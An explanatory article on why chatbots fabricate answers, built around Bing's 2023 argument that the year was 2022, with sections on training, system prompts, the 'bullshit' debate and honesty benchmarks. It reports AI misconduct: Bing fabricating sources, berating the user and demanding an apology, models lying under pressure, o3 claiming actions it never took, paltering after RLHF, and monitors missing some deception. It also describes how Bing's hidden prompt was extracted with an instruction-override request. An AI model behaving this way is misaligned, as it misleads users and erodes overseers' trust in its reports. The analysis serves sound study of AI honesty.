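# Why chatbots make up answers instead of admitting ignorance, and the Bing chatbot that insisted it was 2022

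## The Bing exchange of February 2023 and how such a chatbot works

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that a company trains on a very large body of text until they can produce text of their own. These models answer many questions correctly, but they sometimes confidently give a specific false answer where a careful person would say "I don't know". Researchers usually call this a hallucination. The invented answers are as fluent as the correct ones, so a reader who does not already know the facts has little way to tell them apart.

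A much-quoted example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new Bing with a built-in chatbot and began admitting testers from a waiting list. Within a week, one tester asked the chatbot where a film was showing and ended up arguing with it about what year it was.

### The conversation

The tester, who posts on the forum site Reddit as Curious_Evolver, asked where *Avatar* was showing that day. Bing took this to mean the film of 2009, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the sequel was not showing because it had not come out yet, and gave its release date as 16 December 2022. The user asked for today's date. Bing gave it correctly: 12 February 2023. (The film had by then been in cinemas for about eight weeks.)

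*Bing*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), has the fullest text of what followed. It leaves out one reply, which is quoted in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, a news story by Eleanor Pringle (2023). In that reply, Bing put the contradiction into two consecutive sentences, writing that the release date of 16 December 2022 "is in the future" and that 12 February 2023 "is before December 16, 2022".

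The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing agreed that it could not be, but resolved the contradiction by withdrawing its correct statement that the year was 2023. It wrote that the date was 12 February 2022, apologised for what it called a mistake in its earlier reply, and told the user that the film was still about ten months away.

The user then tried to correct Bing, but it kept insisting that the year was 2022. It told the user to check the date on a device, adding, "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." The user reported that their phone showed 2023. Bing suggested that the phone might be malfunctioning, set to the wrong time zone or infected with a virus, and said it hoped the user could get it fixed. When the user objected that Bing was new and therefore wrong, Bing replied that it had been around since 2009, was "very confident" of the year,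 and could draw on the web, the news and the calendar.

Bing then wrote, "You are the one who is wrong," and accused the user of wasting its time. When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, it said that it sounded assertive. The user offered to give it reasons to believe that it was 2022 (evidently a slip for 2023), but Bing refused even that, calling the user "wrong, confused, and rude". It then wrote the lines that made the exchange famous: "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot."

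At the end, the user asked what would help Bing believe them. Bing replied that nothing would and gave the user three options: admit the error and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Below the reply were two buttons the user could press instead of typing. One read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior".

### Whether the transcript is real

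Curious_Evolver posted screenshots of the conversation to Reddit under a title praising the new chatbot's customer service. On 13 February Jon Uleis shared them on Twitter with a short summary, and the press picked them up from there. In Reddit comments quoted in Vice's *Users Report Microsoft's 'Unhinged' Bing AI Is Lying, Berating Them*, Curious_Evolver called the arguing "Not a nice experience tbh" but also funny.

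Screenshots are easy to forge, and Willison first thought this one looked like a prank. Willison still ended up "pretty sure they're not fake", because the exchange fitted other odd conversations that testers were reporting in the same days and the user's comment history looked like that of an ordinary Reddit member. Willison also cited Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and had seen similar behaviour first-hand. Thompson's evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Thompson had tried to reproduce the reported conversations by typing in the same prompts, which "never seems to work", and got similar behaviour only later, in a different conversation.

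Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected the exchange along with others in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and gave a separate argument, based on their style, that they were real. The examples share the same failures and the heavy repetition typical of text from language models, which Hubinger thought a human would find hard to fake. When Fortune, Pringle's magazine, showed the screenshots to a Microsoft spokesperson, the spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during a preview and did not call the screenshots false.

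The only outright denial came from Bing. When another user gave it a link to Willison's post, it replied that Willison had made the conversation up for entertainment. That reply is not evidence, because the chatbot kept no memory of conversations with other people. Forgery seems unlikely overall. The screenshots can't show how often Bing behaved this way, because they cover a single conversation, picked out because it was startling.

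Bing was hostile in other exchanges too. Fortune (2023) reported that it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that his spouse did not love him. Bing also told a student who had published its instructions that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

### Predicting the next word

A language model works on one small task at a time. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a hundred words takes a hundred or more rounds of this. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different replies on different occasions. (That is an ordinary reason why Thompson might have failed to reproduce the reported conversations.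 Thompson's own guess was that Bing was learning or that Microsoft was updating it.)

In symbols, the model gives a text made of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n$ the probability

$$p(w_1,\ldots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1}),$$

that is, the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it incurs a penalty of $-\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average penalty smaller. Take the sentence "The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong". A model that gave "Neil" a probability of 0.9 at the right place would incur a penalty of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms), and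 a model that gave it 0.01 would incur about 4.6. The penalty depends on which word the text contained. Whether the sentence is true does not enter into it.

Willison concluded from this that completing sentences in a statistically likely way is "the only thing these models know how to do". The training procedure does not support so strong a claim. Developers train a model to predict the next word, but this leaves open what the model has to learn in order to predict well, as *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues. Models learn, for instance, whether a word is serving as a noun or a verb, and which earlier words determine what a pronoun refers to. At the lowest level, one could even say that a model only crunches numbers and does not predict words at all. If that description leaves out something important, calling the model a next-word predictor may do so too.

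OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which covers the model family behind Bing, offers more practical evidence that next-word prediction can give a model a good deal of usable knowledge. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI attributed its exam results mainly to pretraining, the next-word prediction stage. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model did as well, on average, as the finished one. OpenAI also warns in the report that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and can be confidently wrong.

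### The cutoff date

Developers collect pretraining text up to a certain date, called the cutoff. After training, the model's parameters stay the same until the developer trains it again. A user can tell the model something new during a conversation, and the model can use it there, but the next conversation starts without it.

OpenAI says that the great majority of GPT-4's pretraining data ends in September 2021, with a small amount from later. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks (Fortune, 2023), a period that includes the *Avatar* exchange. *The Way of Water* opened about fifteen months after the cutoff, so almost everything the model had learned about the film in pretraining was written before its release.

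### From a text predictor to an assistant

A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further, in stages known together as post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard description. It covers work at OpenAI that started from GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT and Bing.

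The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers to prompts, the text a user sends to the model. The team trained GPT-3 on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict how well the contractors would like an answer and express that as a number. In the last step, the model answered another 31,000 prompts with no human reviewing its answers. The reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the model to give more answers of the kind that scored well. This last step is called reinforcement learning, and the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

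The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user supplies, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

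OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, but it is less clear how much of this training the early version in Bing had received by February 2023. Willison suspected that Microsoft had left it out and relied on written instructions instead, but this was an outsider's guess based on a leaked document containing such instructions.

### The hidden instructions

A company that runs a chatbot begins every conversation with instructions that the user does not see. These instructions are commonly called the system prompt, though Microsoft called them the "metaprompt".

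Bing's instructions became public almost at once. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and write out the beginning of the document above, and it did. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, got essentially the same text by posing as a developer at OpenAI. The match was a fair sign that the chatbot had not invented the text. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that Liu's version was genuine, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

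The copy that Willison printed is von Hagen's. It gives the chatbot the code name Sydney and lays down a page or two of rules, several of which bear directly on the *Avatar* conversation:

- Sydney's internal knowledge was "only current until some point in the year of 2021" and might be inaccurate.
- Sydney should always search the web when a user wanted information, whatever its internal knowledge, and could run up to three searches for a single reply.
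- Where the search results did not fully answer the question, Sydney should use only the facts in them and add nothing of its own.
- Its responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and should avoid being vague.
- After each reply it must suggest short messages that the user might want to send next.

The last of these explains the apology button. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the product and its safeguards, confirms that buttons with suggested prompts appeared after every response. In this conversation, the suggestions repeated the first two of Bing's demands.

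This copy does not include the current date, so it does not show where Bing got the correct "12 February 2023". It also has no instruction for the chatbot to admit when it does not know something. The closest is the rule against adding anything to the search results, but the chatbot could follow that rule by leaving information out without telling the user.

These rules are text, not program code that the chatbot has to execute. According to Ars Technica, the model treats the whole conversation as one long document, with the instructions at the top, and produces a continuation. The instructions make some continuations much more likely than others but do not rule any out. Sydney's rules forbade it to disclose the name Sydney, but it disclosed the name to a number of people within days.

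### Search results in the model's input

A model's context is the text it is given to produce a reply. According to Microsoft, Bing's context contained the user's latest message, the recent part of the conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. Bing could draw only on this text and on what training had left in its parameters.

Microsoft used search results to compensate for the cutoff. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, by Jordi Ribas, who ran the company's search and AI division, describes the procedure. A component called the Orchestrator turned the user's message into one or more search queries, ran them through Bing's ordinary index, and passed the results to the model, which wrote the answer. Microsoft named this combination of search engine and language model Prometheus at the launch. The technique is generally called grounding, and Microsoft calls a statement grounded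 if something in the input supports it.

Even when grounding gives the model the right information, the model can still write something else. Microsoft acknowledged that Bing might include information that was not in its sources, and said early tests suggested this happened more with certain kinds of question, including calculations, company finances and the precise dates of events. It had already happened in the launch demonstration, when Bing summarised the financial results of the clothing company Gap and compared them with those of a competitor, Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton later checked the figures and found that many were made up. For example, Bing gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the correct figure was $2.00.

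It is not clear whether Bing searched while it argued about the year. Willison's text of von Hagen's conversation includes lines in which Bing announces a search. His text of the *Avatar* conversation has no such lines, but he printed only highlights of it. The conversation itself was certainly part of the model's input. Along with the user's later messages, the model received the correct date that Bing had given near the start and, once Bing had written it, the statement that the year was 2022.

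### Microsoft's response

In mid-February, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a mostly positive post on the preview's first seven days. Testers had given 71% of the AI-written answers a thumbs up. Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much search material for questions that call for exact figures, such as those in financial reports, and was considering a switch that would let users choose between precision and creativity.

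Microsoft wrote in the post about the strange conversations that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the user's tone. The company thought most people would never run into this because it took a lot of prompting.

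The *Avatar* conversation does not fit that description well. Willison's version contains about a dozen messages from the user, though the full one may have had a few more. Bing made its first false statement, that the film was not out yet, in answer to the second message, and switched to saying it was 2022 two or three messages later. The user had not been rude up to that point. They had asked about a film, offered a clarification, asked for the date and mildly objected.

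On 17 February, Microsoft announced in another post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was capping the chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one question from the user and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Willison noticed that Bing had also begun to decline questions about itself.

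If the cap had been in force on 12 February, it would have spared Curious_Evolver the scolding and the demand for an apology, which came well after the fifth turn. But the cap limited only the length of a conversation, so it would probably not have prevented the false claim about the film or the change of year.

Microsoft soon loosened the limit. By 24 February, Willison (2023) recorded in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, the daily allowance had risen to 100, and the company was about to introduce a new version of the hidden instructions, the 96th by its own numbering, to change Bing's tone of voice. Willison also quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, on why the company did not simply make Bing more cautious. "You can clamp down on hallucinations", Parakhin wrote, but the result is a "super-boring" chatbot that answers "I don't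 know" all the time or only reads out its search results, and sometimes gets even those wrong. Parakhin thought the fault lay in Bing's tone, which should have been less confident when its answers were uncertain.

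## Error, fabrication, indifference to truth and lying

Vice wrote in a headline that the new Bing was "lying". Microsoft spoke of mistakes, and most researchers would have called the same answers hallucinations. The choice of word has practical consequences, because better information helps someone who is mistaken but not a liar, who already has it.

### Four kinds of false answer

Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by the way to the station and gets wrong directions.

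The passer-by may have made an honest error, which is a false statement that the speaker believes and has decent grounds for. Perhaps they have used the station for years and don't know that the entrance moved last week.

Or they may have no idea where the station is and say "second left, just past the church" anyway. This is a fabrication, a specific false statement presented as fact without an adequate basis.

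The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true in the essay *On Bullshit* (1986), and the literature on chatbots has adopted this sense. For example, a passer-by who wants to seem like a local, and would give the same brisk directions whether they were right or wrong, is bullshitting.

Finally, the passer-by may know the way and lie by deliberately sending the stranger in the wrong direction. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe.

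These categories overlap. Whether a statement is a fabrication depends on the grounds for it, while bullshit and lies depend on the speaker's attitude, so one sentence can be both a fabrication and bullshit. The passer-by who invents a route may also be lying about knowing the way. Bullshit can even be true, since the invented route might happen to lead to the station. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt wrote that bullshitters might not deceive us about the facts, or even about their beliefs, but that they necessarily try to deceive us about their "enterprise", that is, what they are up to.

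### Truthful and honest

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker takes to be true, including how sure the speaker is. A chatbot whose training text ends in 2021, and whose input contains nothing more recent, might name a prime minister who left office in 2022 as the current one. That answer is honest (if a chatbot can be honest at all) but not truthful. If the chatbot guesses a stranger's birthday and states the guess as a fact, the answer will be truthful about once in 365 tries. Even a correct guess is not honest, because the chatbot has presented it as knowledge.

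Developers often confuse accuracy with honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that companies present results on factual quizzes as evidence of honesty, though a model may score better only because it knows more.

### The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that chatbots neither lie nor hallucinate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

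1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth.
2. Developers design a chatbot to continue text in a likely way, so that the result reads as if a person had written it. They do not design it to produce true statements.
3. Either a chatbot has intentions or it has none.
4. If it has none, then it does not intend to convey the truth.
5. If it has some, they are the intentions that fit its design, and these are to be convincing rather than accurate. So it does not intend to convey the truth in this case either.
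6. Either way, the chatbot is indifferent to the truth of what it writes, and what it writes is bullshit.

The conclusion applies to true answers as well as false ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that likely sentences are true more often than chance would predict. But good human bullshit also contains a fair amount of truth, which helps make it convincing.

The paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" uses "soft" bullshit to mean speech produced without concern for its truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, which was Harry Frankfurt's stricter condition. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may meet that condition too, if its function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention, because it then aims to pass for someone with beliefs and an agenda. The paper acknowledges that this depends on disputed views about the mind.

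They also raise an objection to the fourth step. A rock doesn't care about truth either, and nobody accuses rocks of bullshitting. They answer that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertions. But a station departure board does, and it has no intentions either. It would be odd to call its statements, such as "The next train leaves at 10:04", bullshit, because the people who installed the board connected it to the trains. So the lack of intentions proves little, and the argument rests mostly on its second premise, about what chatbots are for.

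Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, challenges that premise by pointing out that a device can track something indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge says that how well this works depends on the training text and on the later training. It works badly for facts that the training text hardly mentions.

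Developers have also begun to train for truth directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on that model, lists reducing factual hallucinations as one aim of the model's training. *ChatGPT is bullshit* describes the design of chatbots almost entirely in terms of next-word prediction, so it takes little account of such training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) does consider post-training and still reaches the Glasgow conclusion, arguing that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This goes too far, because raters can reward truth when they can check it, and InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 after this kind of training.

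Routledge's other objection is that chatbots have no ulterior purpose. Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of one, whereas an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth but is not bullshitting. This objection weakens the charge of hard bullshit. It is less effective against the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater defined as requiring no motive, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "bullshit".

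### Whether a model holds anything to be true

Another reply is that language models represent the world, not just the form of sentences about it. Ren and colleagues list some of the evidence. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, and structured representations of time and space in Meta's Llama 2 models. Others found that once a model has encoded a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it uses the fact consistently across prompts. There is also evidence that models have internal signals of their own ignorance.

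This does not refute the charge of indifference. Human bullshitters also know a great deal about the world, and their fault is that this knowledge does not govern what they say. A reply to Hicks, Humphries and Slater would have to show that a model's representations control its assertions. If a model holds some things to be true, it also meets a condition for lying that a system without beliefs could not meet.

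Scholars dispute whether these representations count as beliefs. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who also apply Frankfurt's word "bullshit" to chatbots, deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense and look to its designers' intentions instead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Machine Bullshit*, they propose the terms "effective belief" for how a model internally represents reality and "effective intent" for which outcomes it prioritizes.

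Ren and colleagues define belief by behaviour. A model believes what it answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it to mislead, provided the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. Even if a model could pass this test merely because its training text was consistent, the definition still identifies an answer that the model gives stably under neutral conditions. Researchers can then change the conditions and see whether the answer changes. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which is consistent with the checks measuring something real.

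### Saying one thing and holding another

The MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) benchmark is built on this definition. It contains 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

The researchers first send the model a human-written "pressure prompt" in which honesty conflicts with another goal. For instance, the model may have to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. In separate conversations, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model classifies each answer by which version of the proposition it supports. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer. Evasive answers and cases with inconsistent neutral answers do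 not count.

| A model's neutral answers | Its answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, consistently (correct) | 11.4% | accurate and honest |
| 9%, consistently (wrong) | 9% | inaccurate but honest |
| 11.4%, consistently (correct) | 5% | accurate belief, but a lie |
| 9%, 11%, 14% | 5% | no stable belief, so not a lie |

(The 11.4% is the true poverty rate; the other figures are made up for illustration.)

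Ren and colleagues tested 30 models widely used in early 2025. Elon Musk's Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 44.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest of the ten rates in their main table, at 26.6%. Across 27 models, more computing power in training was associated with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty (−0.60).

The word "lie" needs care here because lying also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues wrote that intention into the situations, choosing settings in which somebody would plausibly be misled, rather than checking whether the model had it. Some of the prompts ask for text that another person will use. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of prompt, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods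 and requests for disinformation. A model that obeys is doing something wrong, but it is more like a dishonest ghostwriter than someone lying to the person they are talking to. Other prompts have the model mislead its user, and one kind tests whether it will stand by a falsehood it produced earlier.

As a check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its answers had been truthful. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases judged clearly honest or clearly a lie. This is good evidence that the benchmark picks out something the model can recognise. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised a falsehood while answering, since it may have done so only on rereading.

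OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own violations in a separate "confession", a method announced in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). According to the news article *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9%. In another 11% it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, and in 42.2% it rightly confessed to nothing. About a fifth of the answers without a hallucination therefore came with a false confession. This means a confession is not reliable evidence of what the model held true, and a model also can't confess to a falsehood it does not recognise.

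MASK shows that models will contradict what they otherwise hold true when a prompt gives them a reason to. Most of the false answers users complain about come without such a prompt, so the benchmark shows only that those answers could be lies.

### Measuring indifference

Liang and colleagues tried to measure bullshit itself. They compare two things: the probability $p$ that a model gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and the claim $y$ that the model makes to the user, which is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. Their Bullshit Index is

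$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average $p$ of the statements the model presents as true, $\mu_0$ the average for those it presents as false, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of $p$, and $q$ the share it presents as true. The quantity $r$ is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

For example, a model might give four statements a probability of 0.9 and four others 0.1. If it presents only the first four as true, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it presents only the other four as true, $r$ is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on belief as closely as an honest speaker's. If it presents two from each group as true, its claims don't depend on its beliefs, and the index is 1. Honest mistakes don't raise the index, because it compares claims with the model's beliefs, not with the facts.

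The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. An assistant advised a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. Its input stated that the cheapest product had the feature, stated that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF (training on human approval) aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, the assistant asserted that the product had the feature in the following share of cases:

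| What the assistant's input stated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

This is the best evidence so far for Frankfurt's diagnosis, and it also shows the diagnosis's limits. After RLHF, the assistant recommended the product almost regardless of the facts, as an indifferent speaker would. But in a single answer from the bottom row, the input stated that the product lacked the feature, and the assistant told the customer that it had it. A human shop assistant who did that would be lying. The pattern over many answers can therefore be bullshit even though particular answers look like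 lies. Conversely, a model that lied only when lying served its goal would get a middling score on the index and look partly indifferent.

The finding also bears on the argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Before RLHF, the model's claims reflected the information it had to a fair degree, so next-word prediction does not automatically make a model indifferent to truth. Indifference is a matter of degree, and training can increase it. It is uncertain how far this applies to other models, because the before-and-after comparison used only two small models and a reward for immediate user satisfaction, which was likely to encourage overselling.

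Another of their experiments seems to weaken Routledge's point about motive. When they told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, the rate of unverified claims rose by 26.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if a chatbot has no ulterior purpose of its own, the company that deploys it can give it one in the instructions.

Some of the misleading answers were true. An assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk is "paltering", or misleading with true statements. After RLHF, paltering harmed customers' choices in the shop more than unverified claims did. MASK would miss it because it counts only explicit falsehoods. The labels are rough, however. A language model assigned them, and although it agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, the human judges agreed very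 little with one another.

### False accounts of the model's own actions

A model can also make false statements about what it has just done. In these cases, the developer can more easily tell what information the model had, because there is a record of the model's input and actions.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and found that it often described actions it had not taken. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer, although it had no laptop. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it had not finished, and fabricated prior experiences.

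OpenAI calls such behaviour deception, which it defines as a user-facing answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition avoids the question of belief. It requires only a mismatch between the answer and the record. (A reasoning model writes out a "chain of thought" before it answers, so there is something to compare with.)

In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. It classified 87% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. When OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools or made the tools return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. On coding tasks that some obstacle made impossible, they were 47% and 17%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks of these kinds, including requests with important content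 missing, and had rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The improvement is large, but part of it may be specific to situations that resemble the training.

OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to check chains of thought for deception in a sample representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a separate check, about one flag in five was wrong, and the monitor missed about one deceptive conversation in six.

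OpenAI ran these tests again for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added two behaviours it had found in an earlier model: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Progress may not have been steady. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay Hetzscholdt published in October 2026, reports an external test in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The chatbot Claude wrote the essay, so the figure deserves some caution until checked against the test itself.

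### Three cases

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of its most common meanings. Claude answered that it most commonly stood for the Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, which traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Claude's answer also did not match the letters, and it contradicted itself by describing a privately held fund as publicly traded.

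These answers are fabrications. An honest error needs some decent ground for the belief, and it is hard to see what that could be for a meaning that does not exist. The phrases about common usage are fabrications too, since they imply that the chatbot had seen the abbreviation used that way many times. Nothing suggests that any of the chatbots lied by giving one meaning while holding another to be true. One could test this in the manner of MASK by asking each chatbot again in several fresh conversations. If the meanings varied, there would be no stable belief to contradict. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call all three answers soft bullshit, and the label fits, but by their argument it would fit a correct answer equally well.

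When a model describes a chart that the user never supplied, it fabricates the chart's contents and also falsely implies that it has looked at a chart. The second falsehood is about the model's own actions. Hetzscholdt argues in an essay that a system in this position is not lying, since it holds no belief about the missing file, but this overlooks the implied claim to have looked at it. If the chain of thought includes a statement that there is no image and the answer then describes one, the model has contradicted something it had registered, and "lie" is a reasonable word, to the extent that one is willing to speak of intentions. If the chain of thought continues as though the image were there, the evidence supports "fabrication" at most. OpenAI's 87% figure does not distinguish between these two cases.

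Bing's answers in the *Avatar* conversation belong to more than one class. Its first false statement, that the film was not out yet, comes closest to an honest error because it fitted what Bing had learned before its cutoff. But Bing had poor grounds for the statement, since its instructions included a warning about the cutoff and a direction to search.

The claim that the year was 2022 is harder to classify. It contradicted the correct date Bing had given when the user simply asked for it, but MASK requires several consistent neutral answers, and Bing had given only one. MASK also excludes prompts that might change what the model believes, and the user had pointed out a contradiction, which Bing may have resolved in the wrong direction. After that, Bing wrote consistently as if the year were 2022. A lie would require some sign that Bing still believed it was 2023, and nobody outside Microsoft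 had access to its internal scores. The claim was still a fabrication, because Bing had no adequate basis for it and had the correct date in its input.

Bing also cited the web, the news and the calendar as evidence that it was 2022. It invented this support whether or not it had searched. Search results would almost certainly have pointed to 2023, and without a search, Bing was citing sources it had not consulted. If it had not searched, the answer also fits OpenAI's definition of deception, because it misrepresents what the chatbot had done. Bing later said that Willison had made the conversation up, which was also a fabrication, since the chatbot had no way of knowing that.

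## Calibration and abstention: what they mean and how models score

When Bing told Curious_Evolver that it was "very confident" of the year, it was also making a claim about its own reliability. A single answer can't test that claim, because a speaker who accurately claims to be right nine times out of ten will still sometimes be wrong. Researchers therefore compare a model's confidence with its accuracy over many answers. They also count how often it declines to answer, since a model should say "I don't know" when its confidence is low enough.

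### Calibration

Confidence here means the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct, about 90% of those at 90%, and so on. With $c$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid c=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

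The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

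where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ the number of all answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 of them right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.05=0.175$, of which the 90% group contributes 0.15.

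The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. In the example, a correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 58, and dividing by 200 gives a score of 0.29. A model that gave every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25, so these confidence figures are worse than having none.

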